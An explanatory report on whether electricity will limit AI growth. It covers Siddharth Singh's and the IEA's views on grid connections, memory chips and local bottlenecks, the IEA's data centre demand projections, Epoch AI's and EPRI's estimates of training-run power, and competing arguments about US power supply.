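# Siddharth Singh, the IEA and whether electricity will limit AI

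## Siddharth Singh's role and public statements on energy limits

Siddharth Singh is an energy analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris, an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on energy supply and demand. He works in the Office of the Chief Energy Economist and co-leads the agency's work on energy and artificial intelligence with Thomas Spencer, a senior analyst there. They study the electricity used by data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train AI models and run them for users. Whether electricity supply will slow the growth of AI has become a practical question for governments, utilities and AI companies, and the IEA has published worldwide figures on it.

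Singh came to AI from energy policy. He previously held posts at three research institutes (the Wuppertal Institute, the Nansen Institute and TERI), according to ESA Φ-Lab (2026), a European Space Agency laboratory that hosted a talk by Singh and Spencer in July. He contributes to the *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA's flagship report, and wrote *The Great Smog of India* (2018), a book on air pollution.

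The IEA has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of western Europe. China and India have a looser association with it. Spencer and Singh (2025) led the writing of its first special report on AI and energy, *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025. According to the IEA's account of its own programme, the aim was to project how much electricity data centres would use, examine the implications for the power sector, and assess how AI could help run energy systems better. A year later, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked through eleven narrower questions, including whether the investment boom had changed the outlook for demand, whether new data centres were moving away from existing clusters, why some developers were building their own power plants, and whether data centres were pushing up other people's electricity bills.

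### Power, energy and the size of a large cluster

A gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, measures the rate at which a site draws power or a plant supplies it. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running without pause for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Now take a cluster of AI servers whose site can draw 1 GW, cooling included, and suppose that it runs at 80% of that on average:

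1 GW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 GWh, or about 7 TWh a year.

Spencer and colleagues project that the world's data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. One such cluster would account for about 0.7% of the total. The share would be nearly the same using the total of roughly 1,000 TWh that the IEA gave in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

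A giant cluster needs its whole gigawatt at one point on one grid. Planners can't tell from a yearly total whether that point can supply it, even if the cluster looks small by that measure.

### Four meanings of an energy limit

People who warn that energy will limit AI may mean any of four shortages. The simplest is that the power plants of a country, or of the world, cannot produce enough electricity over the year, and only more plants and fuel will help. A grid can also produce enough over the year but run short at peak hours, such as on a freezing evening. Batteries help with this, as do data centres that cut their consumption during those hours.

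The grid connection can also be a limit. A region may have spare power while a developer's chosen site lacks a line, a transformer or a permit, and the wait for one may be longer than the useful life of the chips planned for the site. Finally, power may be available in the right place and on time but cost too much, either for the data centre's owner or for the households that share the grid and its bills.

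Evidence for one of these shortages does little to establish another. A developer in Dublin can face a long wait for a connection even if the world has ample electricity, so the wait does not show a global shortage.

### What Singh has named as the barriers

The most detailed record of Singh's views is The Innovator's *Siddharth Singh On AI's Energy Use*, an interview from June 2026. Jennifer Schenker, the editor, asked about the major barriers to solving AI's energy problem, and Singh named three. Planners and regulators are struggling with a wave of applications for data centres while demand for electricity is rising for other reasons too. Local communities are resisting projects because they are concerned about costs and the environment. The computer industry is also short of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

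That list does not include a worldwide shortage of electricity. Two of the barriers concern permission to build, and the memory shortage would exist even if power were free.

Elsewhere in the interview, Singh came closer to describing a physical limit. Singh said operators would rather connect to the grid, but they build so quickly that the grid cannot always connect them, and several now generate power on site, mostly from natural gas. Singh also said it was vital to reform connection queues, the lists of projects waiting for a grid operator's permission to draw or supply power.

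Schenker put a similar question on 18 June to a panel that included Singh, in a discussion available on Dailymotion. Singh listed grid connections, the pace of building new infrastructure, memory chips, and gas turbines for onsite generation. Power equipment made up more of this answer than of his printed one, and he again did not mention total generation. Another panellist, the chief AI officer of Schneider Electric, rejected outright the idea that the world is running out of energy, saying that data centres use about 0.3% of the world's energy once fuels other than electricity are counted.

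Singh did not rank the barriers in either answer. The order matters because growth depends on the binding constraint, the input in shortest supply. If memory chips are scarcer than grid connections, a government that speeds up a connection will get a powered building with too few servers. If connections are scarcer, the servers will sit in a warehouse. Singh's statements are good evidence that several inputs are scarce at once, but they don't establish which is scarcest.

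Singh made a similar point in an earlier talk, according to notes taken by five students for E4C, a centre at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. *Energy for AI and AI for Energy* (2026) reports him as stressing that the challenge is "not energy scarcity but planning and coordination" between governments, utilities and technology companies. This is the most direct answer on record to the question of total supply, though the wording is the students' paraphrase. The students also noted that about 30 GW of 120 GW of planned data centres were at risk of delay, and they were most surprised by the role of shortages of cables and electrical equipment.

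### Singh's words and the agency's

Much of the interview follows the 2026 report closely. "Planning and regulatory systems are being stretched" appears in both, and the sentences on local opposition and memory are nearly identical. However, Singh's answer in The Innovator leaves out the sentence that opens the passage in the report, where Spencer and colleagues say that bottlenecks in energy supply chains and chip manufacturing have tightened since the first report. Singh brought up gas turbines and grid connections on the panel in the same month, so the omission is not evidence of disagreement.

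Singh's own opinion is therefore hard to separate from the IEA's. Singh coordinated the report with Spencer and may have written those sentences. The report reflects the views of the IEA Secretariat, the agency's staff, but not necessarily those of member governments. The panel better shows what Singh chooses to stress when speaking freely, but the figures there also come from the agency.

Others at the agency have given sharper warnings than Singh. Fatih Birol, its executive director, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that many data centre projects "could be delayed or even cancelled" unless governments, the energy industry and technology companies worked together on power infrastructure, according to the IEA's account of the speech. In IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, Birol also says that countries with secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity will be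 a step ahead. The agency's blurb for a podcast with Singh and Spencer, IEA's *The relationship between energy and AI is evolving rapidly* (2026), describes AI as increasingly constrained by physical bottlenecks, "including for energy". These statements don't contradict Singh, but they put more weight on electricity than his answer to Schenker did.

### Why Singh treats the problem as local

Singh told The Innovator that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and will use 3% by 2030 in the Base Case, the IEA's central projection. Those shares are small, but data centres are concentrated in a few regions. In Ireland and Northern Virginia, two of the main hubs, they use 20-30% of all electricity. Countries with 60% of the world's population have only 9% of data centre capacity. On the panel, Singh said 85% of capacity is in the United States, western Europe and eastern China.

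Data centres also cluster near cities. In the talk that E4C covers, Singh said data centres are typically about 10 km from an urban area, compared with 50 km for factories and 75 km for steel plants. Being close to a city reduces transmission losses, but land there is expensive and the grid already serves a dense population.

The sites are growing too. In *The Energy and AI Nexus*, slides for a May symposium in Equatorial Guinea, Singh (2026) said that a typical large data centre today uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. The largest one under construction would use as much as 2 million households, and the largest one announced would use as much as 5 million. A utility that could supply the first without much trouble might need new power plants and transmission lines for the other two.

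If the shortage is local, developers can build elsewhere and AI as a whole need not slow down, but so far they have not moved far. Singh's colleague Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counted 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States and found 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. That radius includes a good deal of countryside, so the count rules out a widespread move to remote areas but not a gradual one towards the edges of cities.

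Moving abroad may not solve the problem either. Singh told the panel that the problem was becoming "a global issue" despite the concentration, because developers in South and Southeast Asia and parts of Africa are asking for more power than local suppliers can provide. If developers run into local limits wherever they go, those limits start to act like a general one, at least until grids catch up.

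Requests are a poor measure of real demand, however. Singh gave the example of Texas, where connection requests for data centres total 180 GW, about twice the capacity of all the commercial data centres in the world. He asked how many of these requests are speculative. The IEA's own projection suggests that most are, or at least that they are very early. The agency expects the world's data centres to use 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, which corresponds to about 66 GW of new sites at an average load of 80%. Even if all of those sites were in Texas, nearly two-thirds of the requested capacity would still be unbuilt in 2030.

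### Peak hours, prices and new reactors

Singh's comments on peak hours have mostly been about flexibility. When the students asked how to manage rising demand, Singh suggested moving computing work to off-peak hours or to regions with plenty of renewable power. Batteries could also help, and Singh told The Innovator that data centres might hold 20-25 GW of them by 2030. Batteries can also smooth the power draw of AI servers, which can double or halve in less than a second and is difficult for a grid to handle at any hour. Singh was more guarded about running data centres on clean power around the clock with renewables, batteries and flexible computing, and said such efforts exist only on a very small scale.

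Singh's argument about price concerns other customers' bills more than what AI companies can afford. He explained on the panel that power plants and grids are expensive to build, so a large customer with steady, predictable consumption can lower the average price by sharing those costs. Data centres should be such customers, but they arrive quickly and nobody knows how fast they will fill up with working servers. A utility may therefore pay for equipment well before anyone uses it, which pushes prices up. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of the 2026 report, gives the same reasoning but adds that the effect depends on how much spare supply a region has and how regulators divide the costs. Price may still slow AI indirectly, since worry about bills is one of the reasons communities give for opposing data centres.

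New nuclear technology will not relieve any of this soon. Technology companies have agreed to buy power from small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories and assemble on site. Spencer and colleagues put these agreements at 45 GW at the end of 2025, up from about 25 GW a year earlier, but do not expect the first projects to run before about 2030. Singh told The Innovator that the IEA remains "cautious" and expects such reactors to enter use only in the 2030s.

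## The IEA's projections from server shipments

The IEA's analysts estimate how much electricity data centres will use from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. The method in the IEA's *Energy and AI* comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Shipments are easier to forecast than the use of AI because market research companies track chip and server sales closely and publish projections for the next few years.

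### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The analysts add each year's shipments to the stock of servers already running and subtract the servers that owners retire. They then multiply the number of servers of each type by its rated power. The rated power of a server with eight accelerators can exceed 10 kW, compared with less than 2 kW for a server with two.

Servers rarely run at full power, so the analysts convert rated power into average power. The average depends on how busy a server is and how much power it draws when idle, which is about 35% of rated power in a modern machine. Finally, they add the electricity used by storage, networking and overheads such as cooling. Engineers express the overheads as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment.

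Take a 10 kW server with a utilisation rate of 50%, which is about as high as the average gets at large cloud companies. If its power draw rises in a straight line from 35% when idle to 100% when fully busy, it averages 6.75 kW. At a PUE of 1.15, typical of an efficient site, it uses:

6.75 kW × 1.15 × 8,760 hours = about 68,000 kWh a year.

A million such servers would use 68 TWh, about a seventh of what all data centres used in 2025.

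Electricity use can grow faster than shipments because each year's new servers add to those already running. In the 2026 version of the Base Case, accelerator shipments rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres more than triples. Even if shipments stopped growing, consumption would keep rising as long as new servers drew more power than the ones they replaced.

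In the 2025 report, the installed capacity of the world's data centres grows from about 100 GW in 2024 to 225 GW in 2030. At full load, 225 GW would use 1,971 TWh a year, but the report projects 945 TWh, so the average data centre draws just under half of its installed capacity. Large AI clusters run at a higher load than that. The 80% load used earlier to convert the growth in demand into 66 GW of new sites therefore suits AI clusters but is too high for data centres as a whole, which would need about 125 GW of new capacity. That is still less than the 180 GW of connection requests in Texas alone.

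### Supply limits inside the Base Case

The market research company IDC supplied the shipment forecasts for the 2025 report, and Omdia, another such company, supplied them for the 2026 report. Their forecasts reflect what manufacturers can make as well as what customers want. The IEA also allows for bottlenecks in energy supply, so its Base Case projects what companies will probably manage to build and run given the shortages they face.

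Suppose AI companies wanted 40 GW of new servers next year but manufacturers could make only 20 GW. The model would count 20 GW, and the unmet demand would not appear in the results. A modest projection is therefore poor evidence about whether electricity is holding AI back, since a shortage of either power or memory chips could lower the figure.

Shipments can also overstate electricity use, because a shipped server uses no power while it waits in a warehouse for a grid connection. The projection will be too high unless the analysts allow for such delays.

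### The four cases

In their Base Case, Spencer and colleagues project that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. AI-focused data centres account for about 465 TWh of the 2030 total. The other three cases change the assumptions about demand, efficiency and supply. The table shows the 2025 report's versions of the cases, with approximate world totals.

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 | 2035 |
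|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Industry shipment forecasts, current regulation, continued efficiency gains | 945 TWh | 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption, ample chip supply, more freedom over where to build, more onsite generation | 1,250 TWh | Over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in the Base Case, with more efficient software, chips and buildings | Below Base | 970 TWh |
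| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, weak revenue, tight supply chains and local bottlenecks | Near 700 TWh | 700 TWh |

Some of these totals follow from the report's comparisons. Consumption in the Lift-Off Case triples by 2030 and is about 45% above the Base Case in 2035. Consumption in the Headwinds Case levels off after 2030 because better efficiency offsets most of the effect of heavier use.

Lower electricity use does not always mean less AI. Users get the same services in the High Efficiency Case as in the Base Case, with more than 15% less electricity by 2035. The Lift-Off and Headwinds cases are harder to interpret because they change demand and supply together. In the Lift-Off Case, people want more AI and developers can get chips and power more easily. The gap of more than 500 TWh between this case and the Base Case in 2035 therefore does not measure how much AI a lack of electricity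 would prevent. To measure that, the IEA would need a case that kept demand fixed and changed only the supply of power.

The Base Case also assumes that AI's electricity use will grow more slowly than it does now. According to the IEA, consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The Base Case projects that it will triple in the five years to 2030, which requires growth of only about 25% a year. If growth of 50% a year continued, these sites alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the Base Case projects for all data centres.

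Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, attributes the slightly higher total of about 1,000 TWh from November 2026 to the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Euronews links it to the Stated Policies Scenario. According to Evans (2026) in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article on the outlook, this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet all their pledges. The extra 50 TWh would supply about seven 1 GW clusters. Since both totals are rounded, this is a small upward revision at most.

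### Why record investment did not raise the Base Case

Leading cloud and AI computing companies plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. Spencer and colleagues nevertheless left the 2030 projection almost unchanged, because their growth figures already implied $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports a similar sum, $4 trillion, from the November outlook.

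A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000-50,000 per kilowatt, including the computing equipment. At that price, $715 billion would buy 14-18 GW, even if the companies spent all of it on AI. The Base Case adds around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. The comparison is rough, because the $715 billion excludes spending by Chinese companies and many smaller developers. Still, the spending plans are compatible with the Base Case and do not clearly justify a higher projection.

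Companies also cannot immediately get more memory by spending more. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of conventional memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, and by late 2025 manufacturers' stocks had fallen from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Part of the increase in spending therefore goes to higher memory prices rather than more servers.

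A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. War in the Middle East is a further risk because chip factories need helium for cooling, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict damaged its plants. So far manufacturers have kept producing chips by using helium stocks and other suppliers.

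Industry analysts estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Spencer and colleagues describe this as broadly in line with the Base Case, and it makes a much faster expansion unlikely in the next two years. But the ceiling is a quarter higher than the 20 GW a year that the Base Case reaches by 2030, so memory alone cannot explain why the projection is not higher. Finance, customer demand or electricity could be the tighter limit. Morales, a journalist, sums up the November outlook by saying that the real bottleneck is power grids and not AI chips, but that summary is not enough to establish which limit is tightest.

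Finance may limit growth too. In 2026, the largest companies will invest almost all the cash their operations generate, so they are borrowing more. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. The share prices of cloud companies and chip designers stopped rising after October 2025 as investors began to doubt that revenue would catch up with spending. If lenders start to share those doubts, companies may have to scale back their plans.

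Electricity affects the projection mainly through delays. In 2025 the IEA estimated that about 20% of planned data centre projects were at risk of delay, somewhat less than the 25% (30 GW out of 120 GW) in the students' notes on Singh's talk. If a delay pushes a project from 2029 to 2031, total demand in 2030 falls, but the total in 2035 may not change.

Spencer and colleagues moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years, because chip and energy shortages make very rapid growth less likely. After 2030, when manufacturers will have had time to expand, they think demand could be strong enough to justify a case even higher than Lift-Off.

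### Efficiency against heavier use

Future demand depends partly on how much electricity each AI task needs. The IEA says energy use per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Chips account for only a small part of this, since the computing they do per watt has improved by 30-40% a year. Software has contributed more, halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Together, the two give about a fourfold gain a year. Most of the rest comes from running models more efficiently, for instance by processing many requests together, and from using smaller models for simple tasks.

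Ordinary chatbot questions now use very little electricity. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). Spencer and colleagues tested a more generous average of 1 Wh, to allow for some heavier tasks, at 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days = about 3.6 TWh a year.

That is less than 1% of what data centres use today, so text questions cannot account for the tens of gigawatts that AI companies are trying to secure.

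Generating video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, also use much more because they call a model repeatedly and may keep running when no one is waiting for them. Spencer and colleagues estimated that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 Wh for a simple text answer, while an agent making four to six calls to the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on uses about 50 Wh. These figures cover only the graphics chips, and the IEA treats the agent figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

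Ten billion tasks a day at 50 Wh each would use about 180 TWh a year, more than a third of all data centre consumption in 2025. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, it would take three years to offset a thousandfold increase in energy use per task from switching from simple answers to agents. The number of tasks would probably rise in the meantime. Cheaper AI also encourages people to use more of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

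The shipment model does not directly include efficiency per task. If new software lets a server answer ten times as many questions, an equally busy server will still draw about the same power. Electricity use falls only if companies then buy fewer servers or leave them idle more often. So the tenfold gains will reduce the IEA's projection only if they lead industry analysts to expect fewer orders. The Base Case does, however, include improvements in hardware and cooling, such as a fall in the average PUE from 1.41 to 1.29 between 2024 and 2030.

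### How reliable the forecasts are

The shipment forecasts in the 2025 report ended in 2028, and the IEA extended the trend to 2030. The forecasts in the 2026 report covered about five years. The agency calls its results for 2035 exploratory, and they depend much more on assumptions about AI adoption and efficiency than on known factory plans.

Current consumption is uncertain too. Few governments require data centres to report their electricity use, and most large operators do not publish it separately. AI companies have disclosed the energy use of some text prompts, but not how they will divide planned capacity between training, agents, video and other work. The totals for past years are therefore also modelled estimates. The IEA says the 17% growth in 2025 was in line with its projections, but this is weaker evidence than a match with meter readings would be.

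The IEA cites a 2025 study by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă, which found that careful estimates from several methods broadly agree with the IEA's. But Kamiya also contributed to the analysis and drafting of the agency's report, and Coroamă reviewed it. Satellite images provide more independent evidence. The IEA used them to track large AI sites and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. This confirms that companies are building quickly, but the images can't show how many servers are running inside.

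Sceptics think many forecasts of AI's electricity demand are inflated. Amory Lovins, an American physicist known for work on energy efficiency, has warned that utilities may build power plants for data centres that are never built. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who have spent years correcting exaggerated estimates of computing's energy use, also urge caution. Both reviewed the IEA's 2025 report, and Koomey also reviewed the 2026 one, although reviewers do not necessarily endorse the results.

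The historical record gives them some support. Koomey found that US data centres almost doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, which led to fears of runaway growth. But growth then slowed, and from 2005 to 2015 the world's data centres increased their consumption by only 3% a year, while internet traffic grew by more than 25% a year. Companies had moved their computing from small, inefficient server rooms to large data centres, and the servers themselves had improved.

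Companies can't repeat most of that move, because their own server rooms had fallen from 85% of data centre capacity in 2005 to 28% by the time of the 2025 report. AI servers are already busy much of the time, so there is less idle power to save. Global consumption grew by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024, despite further gains in efficiency. The earlier slowdown is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but it gives less support for expecting another slowdown soon.

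Spencer and colleagues share the sceptics' distrust of project pipelines and, like Singh, cite Texas. The queue of large customers waiting to connect to the grid there, most of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, although the highest demand ever recorded on the state's main grid is 85 GW.

Server shipments are a better guide than connection requests, which a developer can make long before paying for any servers. But the forecasts still depend on customers continuing to buy. Analysts may be too optimistic during a boom, or too cautious if memory makers expand faster than expected. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gets higher figures by starting from the computing power that AI companies are acquiring.

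## Epoch AI's estimates of the power AI needs and can get

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres in the United States could get about 30 GW of power by 2030. In Epoch's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote that they could need 100 GW by then if trends continue, but still thought that supply would "probably" keep up. Epoch's forecasts mostly extend recent trends in computing power, so they rise quickly when AI companies buy more chips.

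### From gigawatts to the largest training run

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, and in 2024 these runs were growing about fourfold a year. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked whether growth could physically continue at this pace for the rest of the decade. If it did, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

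To estimate the power for such a run, Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1.7 kW, counting its share of cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long:

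27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = about 5,600 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

Epoch also estimated the largest training run that the power a developer might get would allow. It thought single campuses of 1 to 5 GW would probably be possible by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a campus of up to 5 GW. Campuses of 1 to 5 GW would allow training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

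A developer could get more power by spreading one training run over many sites. US data centres of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Epoch expected other computing to take 60 GW, which left 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of this and gave 80% of its share to a single run, the run would have about 8 GW. These inputs are uncertain, so Epoch gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

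Epoch estimated that the other limits would allow larger training runs. Its median estimate for chip production would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Training data was the most uncertain limit, and delays in passing signals between chips would limit only much larger runs. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible by 2030 and that power would probably limit training first, followed by chips.

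That ranking depended on Epoch's cautious assumption that the power supply would grow only as fast as utilities and independent analysts forecast. But Epoch thought power was "more malleable" than chip production, because many companies can build power plants and few can make advanced chips. It believed power plant builders could add 100 GW with three to five years' notice.

### What the trend in training implies

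Epoch's next major study, with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, estimated what AI developers would want. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency).

If each year computation grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. That is close to the historical rate of 2.2.

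The study assumes that, until 2030, computation grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency improves by 33-52% a year and runs lengthen by only 10-20% a year. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and a developer who trains for much longer than a year will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. The central result is that the power needed for the largest run grows 2.6-fold a year, which would take it from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 12 GW five years later. The study's range for 2030 is 4-16 GW, and the lower end matches the historical trend.

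The assumption about run length pushes the forecast above that trend, but this may not happen in practice. If runs stop getting longer, developers could compensate by building bigger clusters, but they could also accept slower growth in computation. The lower end looks more plausible so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

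The study assumed that AI as a whole had 10 GW of capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected the total in several ways.

| Basis for the projection | Annual growth | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in installed AI chips | 64% in capacity | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% in capacity | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment keeps rising at its 2025 rate | 40% in spending | 100 GW | 50 GW |
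| Investment rises slowly, as Bloomberg Intelligence expects | 5% in spending | 60 GW | 30 GW |

The study's main estimates of AI's power needs are more than 100 GW worldwide and more than 50 GW in the United States. Even the slowest projection is a sixfold increase, because investment at the 2025 level already pays for about 10 GW a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects faster growth, with the US AI industry needing at least 50 GW by 2028.

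None of these projections shows that anyone can supply the power. The study does not model supply limits in detail, and Epoch AI warned in its summary that this much growth may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end of the projections for training runs.

### One training run on 23 sites

A 10 GW training run would need more power than the largest US power plant can produce. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov (October 2025), describes a design that spreads the load across 23 sites linked by a 4,800 km loop of optical fibre. Each site is beside an existing gas plant in the eastern half of the country with 300-800 MW of spare capacity.

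Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of data. The sites then exchange the adjustments they have calculated, combine them and update every copy in the same way before starting the next batch. A batch takes about 5 seconds. The exchange must take less than a quarter of a second if it is to add no more than five days to a 100-day run. With enough fibre, it takes about 220 milliseconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and sending the data takes most of the rest.

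The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The servers would cost another $150 billion. Nvidia has trained a model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, but nobody has shown that the method works reliably at 23 sites with millions of chips.

The run would reach only 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the size of the run that Epoch had expected to need 6 GW. The 2024 estimate assumed better chips and a much longer run. A developer with too few gigawatts can train for longer or wait for more efficient chips, so a power limit doesn't determine the size of a model.

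Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they split training runs across distant sites. Long-distance links add points of failure and make the software more complex. Developers would also need permits in many places, and a future training method might require faster communication than distant sites allow. Splitting a run becomes attractive when no single site can get enough power. Smaller grid connections are easier to obtain, and utilities take less risk on them if an AI company goes bankrupt.

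Distributed training can avoid a local power shortage but not a national one, because the 23 sites would still draw 10 GW in total. Each site would also need its own power agreement.

### The argument that power is a weak bottleneck

In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that electricity was unlikely to slow US AI development much. The article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, where posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse.

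Ho and colleagues argue that US power supply has barely grown for decades because Americans did not want much more power. If supply had fallen short of demand, prices should have risen, but after inflation they have hardly changed in twenty years. This is a fair answer to the many commentators who compare the United States with China, where supply has soared, and conclude that the United States can no longer build. It is weaker evidence that utilities can speed up quickly, since they have not had to.

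The four researchers say AI data centres in the United States will need 30-80 GW by 2030, and they test whether the country could supply 100 GW. That is about 10% of US peak capacity and would require total supply to grow by 2-3% a year, which has not happened since roughly the 1980s. They consider three main sources:

- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030. Small turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than larger plants but take 18-24 months from order to operation instead of 36-48.
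- **Solar.** Installations at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year would add 200 GW in five years. Because solar output varies, this might support only about 40 GW of data centres.
- **Flexible demand.** The existing grid could carry another 76 GW, by one estimate, if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at the busiest times.

The gas figure has to be reduced the most. US customers provide 20-40% of the turbine makers' revenue, and a similar share of 200 GW would be 40-80 GW. Grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak hours, which leaves 32-64 GW for all US customers, not just AI. Mitsubishi Heavy, the third large manufacturer, would add to that total. But the IEA says a data centre that relies on its own gas plants must build 30-70% more capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. AI companies would have to outbid other buyers for a large share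 of the turbines.

Ho and colleagues think AI companies would pay more for power. In a leading data centre, the chips cost about ten times as much as the power, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost by about 18%. A company that has already bought the chips would pay that rather than leave them idle. In its 2024 report, however, Epoch estimated that power could cost 40% as much as the chips by 2030 if developers paid for new gas plants with carbon capture.

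The cost argument gives good reason to doubt that AI companies will be priced out of electricity, but it is less relevant to how long they will wait for it. A rich buyer can pay to move up a turbine maker's list, which makes another buyer wait longer, but paying more doesn't always speed up a permit. The newsletter itself mentions power lines that needed approval from 1,700 landowners.

The four researchers concede that they don't know what share of turbines will go to AI and that nobody has tried flexible demand on anything like this scale. They also concede that large off-grid solar sites remain speculative, because 2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan and batteries would have to supply the power at night. They accept that China can build power plants faster, but consider its shortage of good AI chips a greater handicap. They expect power problems to add "months — but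 not years" to construction, as long as investors keep paying for AI.

### The argument that power will run out

Kirsten Horton, who worked in the UK government's energy department for eight years, wrote *AI is going to run out of power* (2026) for Transformer, a publication about AI. Horton takes the forecast that US AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and extends it at the same growth rate to 500 GW in 2035. Horton says this would require more electricity than all US customers buy today.

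The comparison is close to right if the data centres run near full capacity. At an 80% load, they would draw an average of 400 GW, somewhat less than the 477 GW average output of US power plants in 2023. Either way, the US would need to nearly double its electricity output within a decade.

But growth could stop for other reasons well before then. Adding 450 GW between 2030 and 2035 would cost $18-22 trillion at the $40,000-50,000 per kilowatt that Spencer and colleagues give for advanced AI data centres. The EPRI study also concludes that the fourfold annual growth in training computation must slow, almost certainly by the 2030s. Horton's 500 GW is best read as the power AI would need if the current trend lasted.

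Horton's argument about equipment applies sooner. Buyers now commonly wait more than five years for large gas turbines, and they have recently waited at least as long for the high-voltage transformers that grids need to change the voltage of electricity. In 2024 Epoch put the wait for transformers at up to two years. Ho and colleagues expected developers to avoid such delays by generating power off the grid. Horton replies that a private network large enough for a gigawatt site also needs made-to-order transformers, so solar panels and batteries may work at 100 MW but not at 1 GW.

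If Horton is right about the transformers, the "months" in Epoch's newsletter could become years for any developer who has not already ordered transformers. Manufacturers could build more factories, but they hesitate because of what happened after the last boom. Power companies added more than 200 GW of power plants to US grids between 2000 and 2005, and then new demand disappeared. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed transformer factories and cut 10% of the jobs in that business. The boom also shows that the United States can add about 40 GW a year when buyers commit.

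Horton sees three possible outcomes: companies invest in energy infrastructure early enough to keep growing, the country decides that more capable models are not a priority, or growth slows without anyone choosing it. The first is compatible with Epoch's view. Horton and Epoch disagree mainly about whether companies have waited too long to invest.

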